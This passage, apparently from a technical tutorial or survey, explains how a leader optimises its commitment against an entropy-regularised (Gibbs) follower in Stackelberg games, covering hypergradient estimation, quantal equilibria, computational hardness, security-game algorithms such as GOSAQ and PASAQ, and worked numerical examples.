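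$$dx = -\Big(\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial x^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}.$$

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) bases the leader's update on this expression, which requires inverting the follower's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the follower's policy is a neural network with 10,000 parameters, the Hessian has 100 million entries. Thoma and colleagues warn that inverting it can be both unstable and computationally demanding.

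For a one-shot Gibbs follower, the Hessian is easy to invert by hand. The second derivative of the objective with respect to $\nu(b)$ is $-\tau/\nu(b)$ and the cross-derivatives are zero, so the inverse is diagonal, with entries $-\nu(b)/\tau$. These entries give the factor $\nu(b)/\tau$ in the sensitivity formula, and the constraint that the probabilities sum to one gives the subtracted average.

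The general method is still useful when the response has no closed form, as in Sinha's games with risk-averse players. It requires an invertible Hessian and describes the response only near the current policy. The explicit formula avoids both restrictions, but it is correct only if the follower plays the Gibbs response.

### Estimating the gradient with two rollouts

In a large game the leader can't compute these expectations exactly and has to estimate them from samples. Thoma and colleagues proposed hyper policy gradient descent in 2024. Each update works as follows.

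1. Draw the follower's tastes and outside circumstances if these vary, then a state $s$ and a follower action $b$. The distribution for $s$ can be any that gives every state a positive probability.
2. Start the follower in $s$ with action $b$, record its path and use it to estimate $dQ(s,b)$.
3. Start the follower in $s$ again, let it choose its own action, and use the second path to estimate $dV(s)$.
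4. Subtract to get an estimate of $dA(s,b)$. Multiply it by the derivative of the leader's payoff with respect to $\nu(b \mid s)$, and divide by $\tau$ and by the probability of drawing $s$.
5. Add the direct term and move $\theta$ a small distance in the resulting direction.

Each path stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. This random stopping replaces discounting, so a finite path gives an unbiased estimate of an infinite discounted sum. If the leader's payoff is a discounted sum of rewards, the leader can also estimate the derivative in step 4 from the follower's paths.

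The method comes with a convergence guarantee. It assumes bounded rewards, bounded derivatives of the rewards and log transition probabilities, and a leader payoff that varies smoothly with $\theta$ and $\nu$. It also assumes that the leader can obtain paths from any starting state and action, generated by a follower policy within about $\delta$ of the exact response. After $T$ updates with step size $\alpha$, the expected squared length of the hypergradient, at an iterate chosen at random, is at most of order

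$$\frac{1}{\alpha T} + \delta + \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so does the total. Cutting the squared gradient by a factor of ten therefore takes about 100 times as many updates, and the follower's responses must be ten times as accurate. The method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is near zero, which may not be the leader's best policy. The constants in this guarantee also get worse as the temperature falls, because the bound on the follower's sensitivity contains $1/\tau$.

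The leader doesn't need to know how the follower found its policy. Thoma and colleagues show that soft value iteration, soft Q-learning and natural policy gradient, a standard method for improving a policy directly, can all reach the required accuracy. Soft Q-learning learns from sampled transitions, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly as $1/\delta^2$. If the leader also controls the follower's training, it can stop it at a random time and reweight the result to compensate. The expected number of steps then grows only as a power of $\log(1/\delta)$, but the gradient is noisier.

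One test of the method used a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The follower walks from a start cell to one of two goals, and the leader places penalties on cells to steer it through a target cell. In one setting with $\tau = 0.001$, the method scored 0.91, against 0.58 for an earlier method that computes the gradient exactly and 0.59 for one that compares payoffs at nearby values of $\theta$. The other two methods had converged to a local optimum in which the leader's penalties steered the follower on its way to only one of the goals. Noise in the gradient may help the leader escape such points. In most settings, though, the three methods performed about equally, and at $\tau = 0.005$ the exact gradient did better throughout.

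They also applied it to setting income and sales taxes for two groups of households with different tastes, where it raised social welfare by about 25%. Like Kudo and colleagues, they list reinforcement learning from human feedback as an application of this kind of model.

### Avoiding repeated visits to the same state

The second rollout is hard to get in practice. A leader watching real followers can't return one to an earlier state, and in a continuous state space the follower may never visit the same state twice. Without restarts, the leader can train a function to predict $dV(s)$, but the function's output needs one component for each leader parameter.

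Kudo and colleagues remove the need for $dV$ by rearranging the covariance. A covariance is the average product of two quantities after subtracting the mean from either one:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[Q_L\,(dQ - \mathbb{E}_b[dQ])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_b(Q_L,\,dQ) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[(Q_L - \mathbb{E}_b[Q_L])\,dQ\big].$$

The left side requires $dV(s) = \mathbb{E}_b[dQ(s,b)]$, while the right side requires only the leader's own average, which is a single number per state however many parameters the leader has. The difference $B_L(s,b) = Q_L(s,b) - \mathbb{E}_b[Q_L(s,b)]$ is called the leader's benefit from the follower's action. The algorithm repeats these steps.

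1. The follower computes its response to the current $\theta$.
2. The leader records a batch of paths and obtains the follower's policy and soft values.
3. It updates its estimate of $Q_L$ from the rewards it received.
4. For each state and action on the paths, it averages $Q_L$ over the follower's policy and subtracts the result to get the benefit.
5. It estimates $dQ$ at that point from the remainder of the same path.
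6. It averages the discounted products of benefit and $dQ$, divides by $\tau$, adds the direct term and updates $\theta$.

The running game shows how the choice of mean affects the noise. At $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the true indirect term is −4.2. Suppose the leader knows all the averages exactly and estimates this term from a single follower action.

| Which mean the leader subtracts | Estimate if it sees L (12%) | Estimate if it sees R (88%) | Average | Standard deviation |
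|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $dq$ | 24.7 | −8.1 | −4.2 | 10.6 |
| From $u^\mu$ | −17.6 | −2.4 | −4.2 | 4.9 |
| From both | −31.0 | −0.6 | −4.2 | 9.9 |

Subtracting the leader's mean gives the least noise in this example, but not in general. If a change in $\theta$ raised both of the follower's payoffs by the same large amount, the covariance would stay the same, but the estimates in the middle row would become much noisier.

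Kudo and colleagues argue that the convergence guarantee carries over because their gradient is mathematically the same as the earlier one. This argument holds if the benefit is exact. In practice, the leader learns $Q_L$ from data, and errors in the learned $Q_L$ can bias the gradient.

### Why estimates fail at low temperature

Dividing by $\tau$ magnifies every error in the covariance, and a nearly deterministic follower gives the leader little data to estimate it from. At $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.05$ in the running game, the follower plays L only 1.8% of the time. The true hypergradient is −0.41, so the leader should lower $p$. But a sample of 100 follower actions has a 16% chance of containing no L. The covariance within such a sample is zero, so the leader's estimate is just the direct term, +1, and the leader raises $p$ instead.

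Knowing the follower's exact probabilities helps only partly. Even with the correct mean of $u^\mu$, the leader would miss L's contribution, which is half of the indirect term, and would estimate the gradient at about +0.28. The leader would also need an accurate value for its payoff from an action it hasn't seen.

The two-rollout method degrades more when it is limited to ordinary paths. Estimating $dA$ requires comparing different actions in the same state, but at low temperature the follower nearly always takes the same action there.

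### Experiments with the covariance form

Kudo and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ones in four simulated tasks. For each task, they tuned every method's settings and reported the best.

The four-rooms experiment used only one goal, because a second goal had made the follower take different actions in the same state, which helped the earlier methods. The grid has 104 cells, and each of the follower's moves fails a third of the time. The leader gets 1 when the follower visits the target cell, but its penalties are deducted when the follower reaches the goal. With batches of 100, the proposed method outperformed the others at all three temperatures (0.001, 0.003 and 0.005). One of the other methods differed from it only in which mean it subtracted, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of the rearrangement.

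The two-rollout method got worse as the temperature fell, except in a version that received 10,000 extra simulated paths per update. At $\tau = 0.001$, the versions without extra paths ended up placing no penalties and earned nothing. The direct term contains only the cost of penalties, so a leader that can't detect their effect on the follower removes them.

The second task is heating and cooling a building with four zones. The follower runs two units to keep temperatures near their targets, and the leader chooses the insulation of each zone and the airflow between zones, eight parameters in all. The leader wants even temperatures and low energy use. The covariance method converged to a payoff of about −200 in the fewest updates. Ignoring the follower's response also improved the payoff gradually, since the two players' aims largely agree here. The earlier method, which had to learn an eight-component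 function for $dV$, improved slowly and got worse with some settings. Random sampling of 10,000 parameter choices gave payoffs between roughly −600 and −150, so −200 is good but may not be the best possible.

A three-state Markov game tests whether the leader can resist a short-term gain. From the start state, the follower moves to state A or state B, and the leader receives a reward of 1 whenever the follower moves to A. At A, with probability $p$, the leader plays an action that gives the follower 2 and sends it back to the start through B. Otherwise the follower loses 1 and returns directly to the start, so it can visit A again sooner. The leader therefore wants a low $p$, but not so low that the follower stops choosing A.

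The covariance method settled at $p \approx 0.53$, and the follower almost always chose A. The competing methods settled at about 0.4, where the follower chose A only 47% of the time. A rough calculation that ignores discounting and entropy explains the value 0.4. A trip through A earns the follower $3p$ over an average of $2 + p$ steps, while a trip to B and back earns it 1 over two steps, so both give the same reward per step at $p = 0.4$. The competing methods had therefore made the follower roughly indifferent between A and B, and it visited A about once every 4.7 steps, compared with once every 2.5 under the covariance method.

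One of those competitors ignored the follower's response. Another updated its values as if each state were a separate one-shot leader-follower game. This accounts for the follower's reaction to the leader's current action, but not for how the leader's policy at A affects the follower's earlier decision to go there.

In the last task, both players control a system with linear dynamics. The follower wants to bring it to rest at the origin, while the leader wants it to visit a different point on the way. Over 20 runs, the covariance method did better on average than ignoring the follower's response, but its results varied widely. Kudo and colleagues suggest that policies with higher payoffs are inherently more variable.

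In all four tasks, the simulated follower computed its Gibbs response from the true model. The experiments are good evidence that the covariance form makes better use of limited data, but they don't test a follower that is still learning or departs from the Gibbs policy.

### What the leader must know about the follower

None of these methods lets the leader interfere with the follower's decisions, but they require information about the follower. Kudo and colleagues assume that the leader can see the follower's policy and soft values. Their example is warehouse robots with a built-in planning algorithm. The warehouse designer doesn't want to change the algorithm, but can run it to see how the robots would respond to a new layout. The assumption is much less plausible for human followers.

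The two-rollout method needs the follower's rewards as well as its paths, because it uses the rewards to estimate the follower's soft values. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, point out that this family of methods relies on knowing the true reward function; a reward function that only reproduces the follower's behaviour isn't enough.

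The gate example shows why. Suppose that at $\theta = 0.5$ the leader wrongly believes that G is worth 0.763 to the follower instead of 1.063, and that venturing carries a fixed reward of 0.15. The leader then calculates the value of venturing as $0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.763 = 0.53$. This is the correct value, so the leader predicts the follower's current behaviour correctly. But the leader expects the probability of venturing to rise at a rate of 0.38 as it opens the gate more often, when the true rate is 0.53.

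Changing $\theta$ can expose this error, but collecting more data at the same $\theta$ can't. Kusaka and colleagues use the fact that the follower's transitions change each time the leader improves its policy. They prove that if the reward is linear in known features and the transitions vary enough, combining the estimates from successive updates removes the bias. In their experiments, the resulting gradients pointed in much the same direction as those of a leader that knew the true reward.

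## Choosing the leader's policy against a Gibbs follower

The leader can now predict how the follower responds to any policy, and how the response shifts when the policy changes. It still has to choose a policy. In the one-shot game, committing to $\mu$ gives it

$$J(\mu) = \sum_b \nu_\mu(b)\, u^\mu(b),$$

where $\nu_\mu$ is the Gibbs response to $\mu$ and $u^\mu(b)$ is the leader's expected payoff if the follower plays $b$. A policy that maximises $J$, together with the follower's response to it, is a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium.

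If both players have finitely many actions, an optimal leader policy always exists, because $J$ is continuous and the leader's policies form a closed and bounded set. The same argument works for a follower that plans over finitely many states with $\gamma$ below 1, because the soft Bellman update is a contraction that varies continuously with $\mu$, and so its fixed point does too. With several states, the leader's best commitment may depend on the starting state, whereas a single decision maker has one policy that is optimal from every state.

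Despite continuity, the optimum may not be unique or easy to find, and it can jump when the temperature changes. All three difficulties can arise even when the leader has only two actions.

### The optimum in the running game

The leader's payoff in the running game is $J(p) = 1 + p + 2\nu(R)$, with slope $1 - 4\nu(L)\nu(R)/\tau$. For $\tau$ below 1, the slope is zero where $\nu(R) = (1 \pm \sqrt{1-\tau})/2$. The larger root gives a local maximum at

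$$p^* = \frac12 - \frac{\tau}{2}\log\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\tau}}{1-\sqrt{1-\tau}},$$

and the smaller root gives a local minimum at $1 - p^*$. Beyond that minimum the payoff rises again until $p = 1$, which is a second local maximum.

At $\tau = 0.1$ the leader should play T with probability $p = 0.318$. The follower then plays R 97.4% of the time and the leader gets 3.27. Committing to $p = 1/2$, which is optimal against a rational follower, yields only 2.5. Lowering $p$ slightly to 0.49 raises this only to 2.59, because the follower still plays L 45% of the time.

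| $\tau$ | $p^*$ | Probability of R at $p^*$ | Payoff at $p^*$ | Payoff at $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.997 | 3.465 | 2.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 3.366 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.974 | 3.267 | 2.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.211 | 0.947 | 3.106 | 2.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.854 | 2.766 | 2.238 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.658 | 2.522 | 2.495 |
| 1 | none | – | – | 2.538 |

As the follower becomes noisier, the leader first moves away from the tie to keep R clearly more attractive than L. Above $\tau \approx 0.58$ the leader moves back, because the follower reacts so weakly that the direct gain from playing T matters more. At $\tau \approx 0.935$ the two local maxima both equal 2.51, and the optimal $p$ jumps from 0.26 to 1. The leader's best policy is therefore discontinuous in $\tau$, even though the follower's response is smooth in both $p$ and $\tau$.

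The jump affects the leader's policy more than its payoff. At $\tau = 0.9$, a leader that plays $p = 1$ gets only 0.03 less than the best payoff, although $p = 1$ is far from the optimal policy. The leader's best payoff is lowest at the jump. At higher $\tau$, extra noise helps the leader because a follower facing $p = 1$ plays R only by mistake, and the payoff rises towards 3 as the follower becomes completely random.

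### The low-temperature limit

Against a rational follower that breaks ties in its favour, the leader gets 3.5. Substituting $p^*$ into $J$ shows how far short the quantal Stackelberg payoff falls:

$$3.5 - J(p^*) = \frac{\tau}{2}\log\frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\tau})^2}{\tau} + 1 - \sqrt{1-\tau} \;\approx\; \frac{\tau}{2}\log\frac{4}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The logarithmic term is the loss from staying away from $p = 1/2$, and the other term is the loss from the follower's remaining mistakes. At $\tau = 0.01$ the total is 0.035. The gap closes as $\tau$ falls, but more slowly than in proportion to $\tau$, because the leader has to stay several multiples of $\tau$ away from the tie.

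In other games the gap does not vanish as the temperature falls. Suppose the follower gets the same payoff from both of its actions, but the leader gets 1 from one and 0 from the other. If a rational follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets 1. A Gibbs follower plays each action with probability 0.5, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 at every temperature, whatever policy the leader commits to.

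Let $V$ be the leader's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a finite game, the quantal Stackelberg payoff converges to $V$ as the follower's temperature goes to zero exactly when the leader could get arbitrarily close to $V$ even if a rational follower broke every tie against it.

1. The limit can't exceed $V$. A Gibbs follower sacrifices at most $\tau\log n$, so as $\tau$ falls to zero its policy approaches a best response, and no best response gives the leader more than $V$.
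2. Suppose the leader has a policy that guarantees at least $V - \varepsilon$ under unfavourable tie-breaking. If it keeps to this policy while $\tau$ falls, the follower ends up mixing only among best responses, and each of them gives the leader at least $V - \varepsilon$.
3. Conversely, suppose the quantal payoffs approach $V$. Every action that keeps a positive probability in the limit must then be worth $V$ to the leader, because none can be worth more and the average is $V$. A best response always has probability at least $1/n$ under the Gibbs policy, so it keeps a positive probability. At low temperatures, every best response to the leader's policy is therefore worth almost $V$, and unfavourable tie-breaking would cost the leader almost nothing.

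The running game meets the condition because the leader can commit to a $p$ just below 1/2. All games without coincidences among the payoffs also meet it, by von Stengel and Zamir's theorem. Sinha uses a related condition called inducibility. A response is inducible if it is the follower's only best response, or if arbitrarily small changes to the leader's policy produce unique best responses that come arbitrarily close to it. Convergence is guaranteed if the strong Stackelberg response is inducible. Inducibility fails in the game with identical follower payoffs because no commitment makes the better action uniquely optimal.

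The equivalence holds for a leader that maximises its expected payoff. In Sinha's example, a risk-averse leader wants the follower to mix evenly. That response is not inducible, but a Gibbs follower mixes evenly at $p = 1/2$ whatever its temperature.

### Quantal Nash equilibrium

Computing the leader's policy by alternating between the two players' responses ignores the indirect term of the leader's gradient, the part that comes from the follower's reaction. This method finds the follower's response to the current policy, then the leader's best reply to that response, and repeats. If it converges, it reaches what Milec and colleagues call a quantal Nash equilibrium, in which the follower plays a quantal response to $\mu$ and $\mu$ is the leader's best response to that fixed follower policy.

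In the running game, this mistake lowers the leader's payoff from 3.27 to 2.00 at $\tau = 0.1$. T earns the leader 1 more than B against any fixed follower policy, so the only quantal Nash equilibrium has $p = 1$. This equilibrium coincides with the leader's optimal commitment only when $\tau$ is above 0.935.

In a zero-sum game between rational players, the leader gains nothing from committing, and its Nash and Stackelberg policies are the same. Milec and colleagues show that this is no longer true when the follower is noisy. In their Game 1, the leader chooses between X and Y and receives the amounts below from the follower.

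| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | −4 | −5 | 8 | −4 |
| **Y** | −5 | −4 | −4 | 8 |

In this small game, $1/\tau = 0.92$. If the leader mixes X and Y evenly, the follower is equally likely to choose A or B, and equally likely to choose C or D. X and Y then earn the leader the same payoff, so the even mixture is a quantal Nash equilibrium, worth −4.484 to the leader. It is also a local maximum of $J$. But the leader does slightly better, at −4.476, by playing X with probability about 0.11 or 0.89, because the follower then mistakenly chooses C or D more often. These two policies are equally good by symmetry, so $J$ has three local maxima, two of them global.

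The optimal commitment may include an action that is strictly worse for the leader than another action, whatever the follower does. A leader facing a rational follower in a zero-sum game would never play such an action. Against a noisy follower, playing it occasionally can help the leader if it narrows the gap between the follower's payoffs, because the follower is then more likely to make serious mistakes.

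A quantal Nash policy can also earn less than the ordinary Nash policy, which ignores the follower's noise. Milec and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which the ordinary Nash policy earns 1.644 against a quantal follower and the quantal Nash policy earns 1.637. In their experiments, however, quantal Nash usually did better than Nash.

All of this assumes the follower knows the leader's policy. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, point out that this is reasonable in repeated play but not when agents meet for the first time. Their system, Albatross, models weak players as acting in a logit equilibrium, where everyone is noisy, and computes a smoothed best reply to that behaviour. This makes sense when the leader cannot announce a commitment. With this approach, the leader in the running game would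 again play T almost always, and so give up the gain from committing.

### Why the optimisation is hard

Each follower probability is a ratio of exponentials, so $J$ is generally not concave, and a local maximum may be far from optimal. In games with many decisions, there can be too many local maxima to search.

Milec and colleagues use this to prove that computing a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in sequential games where players don't see all of each other's moves, even if the game is zero-sum and the follower uses the logit rule. An efficient general algorithm would therefore give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. The proof encodes the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. The leader assigns each number to a group, and the follower doesn't see these choices. The follower has two actions, each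 of which lowers its payoff by the sum of one group, so it is more likely to choose the action with the smaller sum. The leader does best when the sums are equal and the follower chooses each action with equal probability.

The leader could avoid choosing a group for each number by assigning it to each group with probability 1/2. To prevent this, the construction ties each choice to a side game like Game 1, in which the even mixture is suboptimal and there is one optimum on either side of it. The leader must pick one of the two optima for each number, so 100 numbers give $2^{100}$ combinations.

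The follower in this theorem differs from the planning follower described earlier because it applies the logit rule at each decision to counterfactual values, which are payoffs weighted by the probability that the leader and chance would bring the game to that point. Its choices are therefore noisier in situations that the leader makes unlikely. In the gate example with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this follower would pick the good action in G with probability 0.60, while the soft Bellman equations give 0.88.

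Finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is also hard, even in one-shot games. At a low enough temperature, a quantal response is almost a best response, so a quantal Nash equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems.

Sinha proves that even approximating the leader's best payoff is NP-hard in one-shot games where the follower's risk aversion makes its best response unique and continuous without any entropy term. The proof is a reduction from the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it covers errors of up to about 0.000025, so it leaves open whether an efficient method could achieve a more useful accuracy such as 0.01. The follower in the construction doesn't play a Gibbs policy, but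 the result shows that a unique, continuous response is not enough to make the leader's problem easy.

### Searching over payoffs instead of policies

One way to find a global optimum is to guess the leader's payoff and check whether any policy achieves it. Write $J(\mu) = N(\mu)/D(\mu)$, where

$$N(\mu) = \sum_b u^\mu(b)\exp(r^\mu(b)/\tau), \qquad D(\mu) = \sum_b \exp(r^\mu(b)/\tau).$$

Since $D$ is positive, some policy earns at least $c$ exactly when the maximum of $N(\mu) - cD(\mu)$ is at least zero, so we can check each $c$ without maximising a ratio. A binary search over $c$ halves the range containing the optimal payoff with each check. The running game's payoffs lie between 1 and 4, so nine checks find the optimal payoff to within 0.01.

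Dinkelbach's method uses each check more efficiently than halving the range does. It takes the policy that maximises $N - cD$ and uses that policy's actual payoff as the next $c$. In the running game at $\tau = 0.1$, starting from $p = 1/2$, the successive payoffs are 2.5, 3.000, 3.099, 3.190, 3.251, 3.266 and 3.267. The method does not get stuck at local maxima of $J$, but each step requires the global maximum of $N - cD$, which is still a non-concave problem for games in general. Milec and colleagues cite separate work by some of them that develops a Dinkelbach-type algorithm that provably finds the global optimum in one-shot games.

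Security games have a structure that makes each check easy. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, let the defender choose the probability $x_i$ of guarding each target $i$, with at most $M$ guards in total. The attacker's expected payoff from target $i$ is $R_i - k_i x_i$ and the defender's is $P_i + \alpha_i x_i$, with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ positive. They replace $x_i$ by $y_i = \exp(-k_i x_i/\tau)$, which gives

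$$N - cD = \sum_i e^{R_i/\tau}\Big[(P_i - c)\,y_i - \frac{\alpha_i\tau}{k_i}\,y_i\log y_i\Big].$$

The function $-y\log y$ is concave, so the sum is concave in the new variables. The limit on guards becomes $-\sum_i (\tau/k_i)\log y_i \le M$, which defines a convex set. A standard solver can therefore find the maximum, and the full algorithm, GOSAQ, comes within any chosen tolerance of the global optimum in polynomial time.

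The substitution depends on each target having its own $x_i$, and on guards helping the defender while hurting the attacker. In the running game, raising $p$ affects both follower actions at once and makes L better for both players, so the substitution doesn't produce a concave problem.

It also fails when guards can't be assigned freely. For example, an air marshal who flies from A to B can only continue on a flight that leaves from B, so the guarding probabilities must come from a mixture of feasible schedules. That requirement is linear in $x_i$ but nonlinear in $y_i$, so the set of allowed policies is no longer convex in $y_i$.

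For this case, Yang and colleagues developed PASAQ, which keeps the original $x_i$ and approximates the two curves $e^{-k_ix_i/\tau}$ and $x_ie^{-k_ix_i/\tau}$ by $K$ straight segments each. Yes-or-no variables ensure that the segments fill in order. Each check becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist, although the worst-case running time is exponential. The user has to choose $K$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the binary search, and the defender's loss is at most

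$$\frac{2C_1}{K} + (C_2+1)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the payoffs and the temperature. These constants grow exponentially in $1/\tau$. For the most extreme payoffs in Yang and colleagues' own experiments, with $\tau = 1.32$ and ten segments, the bound exceeds 100 billion points in a game whose payoffs lie between −10 and 10. The formula proves that enough segments will eventually suffice, but it can't tell a user how many to choose.

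In practice, ten segments were enough for PASAQ's solutions to be almost as good as GOSAQ's when Yang and colleagues ran 50 random games for each combination of settings, with up to 1,000 targets. Without scheduling constraints, the two algorithms took similar time, so GOSAQ's stronger guarantee makes it the better choice. With constraints, GOSAQ loses that guarantee and its running time grew exponentially, while PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 feasible assignments in under four minutes. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol planner, uses PASAQ.

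### Gradient ascent with restarts

When a game lacks this structure, the leader can follow the gradient of $J$ from several starting points and keep the best result. In the running game at $\tau = 0.1$, small gradient steps lead to the optimum if $p$ starts below 0.682 and to $p = 1$ if it starts above 0.682. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds 68% of the time, and the chance that ten independent random starts all fail is about 1 in 100,000.

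This success rate doesn't hold in larger games. Yang and colleagues compared their two algorithms with an earlier method that ran a local search from 20 or 100 starting points. The earlier method's solutions got worse quickly as the number of targets rose, and using 100 starts instead of 20 improved them very little. It was also slower than both new algorithms in games without scheduling constraints.

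The leader must also choose a step size. At $\tau = 0.01$, the optimum in the running game is at $p = 0.470$ and the local minimum is at $p = 0.530$. A single step of more than 0.06 can therefore carry the leader from the optimum into the region where the gradient points towards $p = 1$. Accepting a step only if it raises the payoff prevents this.

A leader could also begin with a high temperature, where the payoff is smoother, and lower it gradually. In the running game this leads to the wrong answer, because $p = 1$ is the only maximum at $\tau = 1$ and remains a local maximum at every lower temperature. A leader that starts there and tracks the maximum as the temperature falls ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of almost 3.5. Lowering the temperature gradually makes each climb easier, but the leader still needs restarts.

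Sinha combines these precautions for followers that are averse to risk. Such a follower may, for example, maximise

$$-\frac{1}{\theta_F}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\theta_F X)\big],$$

where $X$ is its random payoff and a larger $\theta_F$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. It may strictly prefer a mixture to any pure action, because mixing hedges against uncertainty about the environment. Because the regularised response has no closed form here, the algorithm solves for it numerically at every step and differentiates it implicitly. It rejects steps that don't raise the payoff enough, lowers $\tau$ from 0.001 to 0.000001, and finally compares the restarts using the follower's true response without entropy.

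If at least one restart reaches the global maximum of the smoothed problem, the leader's payoff is within $2d_\tau$ of the best possible, where $d_\tau$ is the largest total difference between the smoothed and true response probabilities over all leader policies. The algorithm does not provide a way to confirm that any restart did so. The guarantee also relies on $d_\tau$ falling to zero as the temperature falls, which requires the true response to be unique and continuous. Sinha gives conditions on the follower's risk attitude and payoffs under which it is. In the running game, the true response jumps at $p = 1/2$, so $d_\tau$ never falls below 1 and the guarantee would be useless however small the temperature.

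On simulated security games with 40 to 400 targets, the gradient method with ten restarts achieved payoffs comparable to those of a commercial solver working on an exact formulation. The gradient method finished much earlier on small and medium games. On the largest games, both reached the one-hour limit and neither was consistently better.

Milec and colleagues found gradient ascent too slow for very large games, although it gave the best payoffs against the noisy follower where it could run. They turned to counterfactual regret minimisation, an iterative method that made strong poker programs possible. From more than 20,000 test games, they conjecture that it converges to a quantal Nash equilibrium when applied directly to a quantal opponent. Their improved version trains the leader against an opponent that sometimes plays the quantal response and otherwise plays an exact best response.

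The test used a bidding card game with almost 100 million possible histories. The table gives results relative to the value of the game between rational players.

| Leader's policy | Gain against a quantal follower | Loss against a rational follower |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Trained against the mixture | 2.41 | 3.85 |

Planning for a noisy follower doubled the leader's gain, but the leader would lose heavily if the follower were rational. The mixture did slightly better than quantal Nash in both respects.

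### When the leader can revise its plan

In the examples so far, the leader keeps its commitment. Zhang and Zhou describe a sponsor and a developer who can each abandon a project now, abandon it at date 1, or complete it at date 2 for a payoff of 4 each. The developer gets 3 by leaving now. At date 1 the sponsor could liquidate the project for 5, which would leave the developer with 2. If the sponsor commits to liquidating with probability $P$, the developer expects $2P + 4(1-P) = 4 - 2P$ from staying. It therefore stays if $P$ is below 1/2, and the sponsor's expected payoff is $4 + P$. At $P = 1/2$ the developer leaves and the sponsor's payoff drops from almost 4.5 to 2, as at the cliff in the running game.

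Adding entropy to the developer's objective restores an optimal commitment. But Zhang and Zhou's existence theorem guarantees only a plan that the leader would never want to revise, which may be worth much less to the leader than the best commitment. At date 1 the sponsor prefers 5 to 4 and would liquidate for certain. The developer would foresee this and leave at once, so without the power to commit, the sponsor's best option is to end the project immediately for 3.

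The entropy term guarantees an equilibrium at any positive temperature $\tau$, even if the state can take a continuum of values. If $\tau$ is below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\log 2$, where $\gamma$ is the follower's discount factor, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from this equilibrium in the original game. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means a temperature below 0.0144. In games with finitely many states, the regularised equilibria also have limit points as $\tau$ falls to zero, and at least one is an exact equilibrium of the original game in which the follower may break ties as needed. Zhang and Zhou note that a standard fixed-point theorem proves existence directly in the finite case, so entropy is most useful when the state space is continuous, where the existence of an exact equilibrium is still an open question.

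### Learning by alternating responses

In a Markov game studied by He and colleagues, a leader and a follower take turns learning. The follower learns its best response to the leader's current policy, and the leader then learns its best response to the follower's policy. He and colleagues prove that this process converges to a unique fixed point if both best responses are unique and Lipschitz and the product of their Lipschitz constants is below 1.

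Without regularisation, these conditions are almost trivial in a finite game. A unique best response is pure, and a pure response that varies continuously with the opponent's policy must be constant. With entropy regularisation, non-constant responses can also meet the conditions, because Gibbs responses are unique and change smoothly. Convergence still isn't guaranteed, since the follower's Lipschitz constant can grow in proportion to $1/\tau$ and push the product above 1.

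He and colleagues call the fixed point a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium, but in their definition the leader responds to a fixed follower policy, so it is a Nash-type solution, like the quantal Nash equilibrium. The running game easily satisfies their condition because the leader always replies with T. The process converges at once to $p = 1$, which shows that reliable convergence doesn't imply a good commitment.

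The approach extends to a leader facing a very large population of identical followers, each too small to affect the total. In this mean-field model, each follower responds to the leader's policy and to the distribution of everyone's states and actions. The leader changes its policy again only after the followers' policy and the population distribution have adjusted to each other and become consistent. Uniqueness requires further limits on how strongly the policies and the distribution react to one another.

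He and colleagues apply the method to a simulated electricity market in which a utility sets tariffs for households at three locations, some with solar panels and batteries. The utility wants households to spend similar shares of their income on electricity. Over 100 simulated days, wholesale prices became less volatile and the utility learned to charge richer households higher fixed fees. The simulation shows that alternating learning can settle on sensible tariffs in a fairly complex setting. They don't compare these tariffs with the best ones the utility could have committed to, so it is unknown how much worse the utility does by ignoring the households' reactions.

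## Estimating the follower's payoffs and temperature from its actions

A leader often doesn't know the follower's payoffs and sees only which actions it takes after each commitment. The Gibbs policy lets the leader work backwards from those actions. Dividing two probabilities cancels the partition function and leaves

$$\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(b')} = \frac{q(b)-q(b')}{\tau}.$$

If the follower plays R 73.1% of the time, its log odds of R against L are 1, so R's induced payoff exceeds L's by the temperature.

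In the running game, suppose the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. Let $x$ be what the follower gains by playing L instead of R when the leader plays T, and let $y$ be what it gains by playing R instead of L when the leader plays B. Both are really 1. The log odds of R are then

$$\ell(p) = \frac{(1-p)\,y - p\,x}{\tau}.$$

### What the actions cannot reveal

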